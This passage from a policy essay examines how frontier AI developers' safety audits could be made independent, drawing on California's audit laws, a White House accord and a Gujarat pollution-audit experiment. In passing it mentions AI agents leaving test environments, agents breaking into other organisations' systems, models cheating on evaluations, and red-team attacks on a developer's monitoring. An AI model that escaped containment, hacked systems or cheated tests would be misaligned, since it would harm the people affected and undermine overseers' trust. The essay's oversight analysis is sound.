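Administration officials met the companies on 3 December and set dates, according to CNA (2026). The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026. They committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim to" have the board committee review compliance by the same date.

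A company may therefore hire its auditor a month before it has settled what the auditor should check. A good auditor could use that month to argue for stronger standards, but a company that wanted weak ones could choose an auditor who was unlikely to object. The directors will also learn little from the first board review, because an auditor who starts at the end of December will have had about four weeks by then. A METR researcher needed three weeks just to attack some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems.

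The signatories did acknowledge that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

### Audit laws in California and Illinois

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on auditors on 9 September, but neither requires developers to have an audit. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of the laws, said the state could not expect industry "to simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

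Her law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may audit the controls that companies need to comply with state law. An auditor can't take on a company if a financial or other tie would probably impair its objectivity, and it can't assess its own earlier work. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) adds that the auditor must keep its reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. The auditor gives its report to the company it audited.

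The other law, SB 813, creates a higher grade of auditor called an independent verification organisation. The state's Government Operations Agency will decide who qualifies. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a verifier may accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This prevents the most direct kind of bribe, but the $4.5 million above still depends on keeping the client.

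Verifiers propose their own tests and methods when they apply. An earlier version of SB 813 would have had a state commission write the standards, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Each verifier must report once a year to the agency and the legislature. The report covers the verifier's methods, governance and funding, not its findings.

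Companies may still choose an audit because it could help them if someone sues over harm from a model. The audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. An early draft would have protected certified developers much more, by having courts presume they had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). Dropping this presumption was probably wise because, although developers now have less reason to get an audit, they also gain less by finding a lenient auditor.

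Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. This requirement stops a company from skipping audits altogether or commissioning one only when it expects a good result. But requiring audits doesn't by itself make the auditor independent, as Gujarat's experience with compulsory audits shows.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September Anthropic and OpenAI also pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Amodei suggested that METR could help vet Anthropic's safety practices.

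Conrad Stosz, the former CAISI head, objects that the companies would both choose the evaluators and set the auditing criteria. He told the Associated Press that it was "a little ambiguous what embedded evaluators means", and asked whether the evaluators would get enough access to investigate thoroughly without losing their independence.

Stosz works at Transluce, a lab that has tested systems for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and he chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, which is drafting best practices for the field. He would gain influence if evaluators wrote the criteria instead of developers. But he also has something to lose by questioning the pledges, since they could bring Transluce work.

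OpenAI's representatives have argued that the industry needs independent auditors if the government won't regulate it. They have a point, because even an auditor that the developer chose can find things the developer missed, as METR did when it tested Anthropic's internal security. METR's influence depends on its reputation for honesty, which may matter more to it than any one company's goodwill. A commercial auditor with staff to pay might find it harder to be as frank.

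| | Who appoints | Who pays | Who sets the criteria | Who reads the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Developer | Developer | Developers, meeting together | A committee of the developer's board |
| California | Developer, if it wants an audit | Usually the developer | Verifiers propose methods, and the state decides who qualifies | Developer |
| Embedded evaluators | Developer | Unclear | Developer, on Stosz's account | Developer, and others if it agrees |

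California may change its own arrangement. On 18 September Newsom ordered the agency to bring forward its work on the two laws, so its rules for choosing verifiers are due by 1 May 2027. He also asked for expert advice by 16 November on whether to place verifiers inside frontier developers. If the state placed verifiers there and chose them itself, it would answer much of Stosz's criticism.

### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

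The best evidence on whether such details matter comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different way of hiring the auditors who measure factory pollution (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme had required plants with high pollution potential to submit an audit every year. The plant chose and paid an auditor, who was supposed to visit three times, measure air and water pollution, and send a report to the plant and the state regulator. The scheme had sensible safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off those that filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

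Plants reported paying about $480 for an audit, but a proper audit cost about $800 at a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

The experiment covered all 473 plants subject to these audits in two industrial regions. The researchers put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules for two years. They assigned each of these plants an auditor by lottery and paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned about $700 per audit and the most accurate half about $1,050.

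Near the end, the colleges also took repeat readings at a sample of plants under the old rules. For particles in the air, only 7% of the auditors' readings were above the legal limit, but 59% of the repeat readings were. Auditors reported 73% of their readings as just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, about 29% of auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit.

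The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants that hadn't hired them, so the drop was not simply due to more honest auditors taking part. Some false reporting continued, since too many readings still fell just below the limit.

Pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings spread around their average), partly because of a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the fall was between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limit did not rise significantly.

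The dirtiest plants, for which the regulator reserves its harshest penalties, cut pollution the most. The threat of those penalties was credible because the regulator had cut off water or power to about a tenth of the plants in the year before the study.

Duflo and colleagues tested the new rules as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. The pollution that auditors reported jumped when their pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that the pay change helped. But the researchers introduced it for everyone under the new rules at once, so they had no randomized comparison.

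### What carries over to AI

California's laws are worryingly similar to Gujarat's old audit system. Both rely on qualified auditors, conflict-of-interest rules and the threat of removal, but let the audited company choose and pay its auditor. In Gujarat these safeguards failed badly, even though audits were compulsory and the regulator received every report.

Random assignment and a central fund would be easy to copy. Developers could pay into the fund in proportion to their revenue, and a public body could pick each developer's auditor at random from a list of qualified organisations. A developer could object to an auditor for a good reason, such as work for a rival, but it couldn't choose the replacement.

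The repeat readings are much harder to adopt for AI. Two chemists who sample the same pipe with the same method should get similar answers, and when they don't, one of them has probably made a mistake or lied. AI has no agreed measurement to repeat in this way. Even METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it counted cheating. Andrew Strait, who recently left UK AISI, told the Associated Press that there are no universal standards for testing the safety and security of AI systems. If regulators paid auditors for agreeing with a second laboratory, the auditors would learn to copy that laboratory's methods and miss whatever it missed.

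Some of an AI auditor's work can be rechecked, much like a pollution reading. A second team could check whether the company ran every test it had promised, whether anyone investigated an alarm, and how often agents left their test environment. Rechecking a random 20% of these records would catch an auditor who routinely signed off on work that nobody had done. If an auditor hid ten bad records, the chance of missing all of them would be about 11%, but if the auditor hid a single disaster, the chance of missing it would be 80%. In Gujarat, false readings were so common that a 20% check was plenty. For AI, the recheckers should look at every serious incident and a sample of the rest.

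Honest audits also changed what the factories did because a regulator read the reports and could punish the worst polluters. A board committee can order repairs, but to punish the company it would have to punish its own. The Gujarat results are therefore little evidence of whether the accord would make models safer, even if the auditors were perfectly honest.

### Licensed private verifiers

Some scholars want private organisations to do much more than audit. Gillian Hadfield has proposed "regulatory markets", in which governments license private regulators and developers must pay those regulators to oversee them. Dean Ball has argued for a similar system, and the nonprofit Fathom has turned his version into model legislation. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* sets out the reasoning, which is that legislators and agencies understand AI systems less well than the companies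 that build them, and that fixed rules soon go out of date. On this view, the government should set the level of safety it wants and let verifiers compete to find the best ways of checking it.

The proposal addresses a real problem, because an agency that needs years to write a rule cannot keep up with models that change every few months. A verifier can rewrite a test in a week, and could also pay salaries that a government would find hard to match.

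Lawmakers are already trying versions of it. Connecticut has passed a law that lets the state approve up to five verifiers in a pilot scheme. Their certificates would help companies in court but not fully protect them. The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill that Anthropic's leaked draft resembled, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, who would report to federal overseers. This is a clear improvement on the White House accord because people outside the company would receive the findings.

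LawAI's main objection is that developers would typically still select and pay the verifier. Competition makes this worse, because verifiers would compete to please whoever hired them and would improve their tests only if that client wanted better ones. Gujarat's auditors competed so hard that their prices were too low to pay for real measurements.

A government could prevent this by withdrawing licences from lenient verifiers, but first it would have to identify them. If verifiers are judged by whether their clients cause catastrophes, a lenient one could pass for decades. Licensing seems worth trying if a public body assigns the verifiers and rechecks their work. Otherwise, it would mostly give official approval to verifiers who still have a conflict of interest.

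### Making insurers pay for mistakes

LawAI would instead require developers to buy liability insurance, which pays victims when the developer is legally responsible for harm. An insurer that misses a danger loses its own money, rather than just some reputation as an auditor might.

Suppose an insurer covers a developer for up to $1 billion and thinks there is a 1% chance each year that it will have to pay the full amount. It expects to pay $10 million a year on average, so it might charge $12 million. If the true chance is 3%, it will pay $30 million a year on average and lose $18 million. It therefore has a strong reason to inspect the developer's controls before setting the price, and a developer with better controls can get cheaper cover. The developer may still choose its insurer, but an insurer that overlooks risks to win customers will eventually have to pay the resulting claims.

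That could work well for incidents like those in 2026, when agents broke into other organisations' systems several times, because insurers would soon have claims to learn from. It would work much less well for catastrophes. At a 3% yearly risk, there is about a 74% chance of ten years without a claim, and during that time the insurer charging $12 million would look very profitable. An insurer that can lose at most $1 billion also has no financial reason to care whether a disaster costs $2 billion or $200 billion.

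Officials might also learn little from the insurer, because they would see only the premium unless the law made it share its findings. A sharp rise in one developer's premium would still be a useful warning, since the insurer would be backing its opinion with money.

### The shortage of qualified people

All these plans need people who understand frontier models well enough to notice what a developer has left out, but not necessarily many of them. If a yearly audit took six specialists three months, auditing the accord's six signatories would take the equivalent of nine full-time specialists. Permanently embedding six evaluators at each company would take 36.

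But many of the best candidates work for the developers, own their shares or hope to join them. California's AB 1405 bars an auditor from assigning someone who was responsible for the same work at the company within the past 12 months. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that an earlier draft would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law only forbids them to seek or accept one during the audit. The change makes it easier to recruit auditors, who may not want to rule out well-paid jobs for a year, but an auditor can also hope that a friendly report will lead to a job offer.

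It is also hard to tell which auditors are qualified. According to Citizen Portal, a witness for the California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405, arguing that no objective standards exist for judging AI auditors. The Chamber represents businesses that might have to pay for audits, but Strait's remark about the lack of testing standards supports the witness's claim.

The shortage of auditors weakens the threat to remove a bad one. In the second year of the Gujarat experiment, 34 firms were doing audits and more firms wanted to join the new system than it could use, so the regulator could have done without any one of them. If only four organisations can audit a frontier developer, removing one takes away a quarter of the capacity. The shortage is also a problem for licensed verifiers, because a market with four sellers may provide little of the competition its supporters count on.

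Insurance would probably need the most specialists. If three insurers wanted to inspect a developer before quoting a price, three teams would do much the same work. They could share one inspection, but then someone would have to decide who carried it out and who paid.

Auditors could save time by using AI to read records, as Anthropic did when it searched its old test runs. A different company's model would be better for this, since one from the same company may share the blind spots of the system it is checking.

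Assigning auditors centrally would not need more specialists than the accord already does, because the six companies have agreed to hire auditors. They could pay the same fees into a common fund and let a public body decide who audits whom. Making those assignments takes far fewer staff than auditing, so even CAISI could probably manage it on its present budget.
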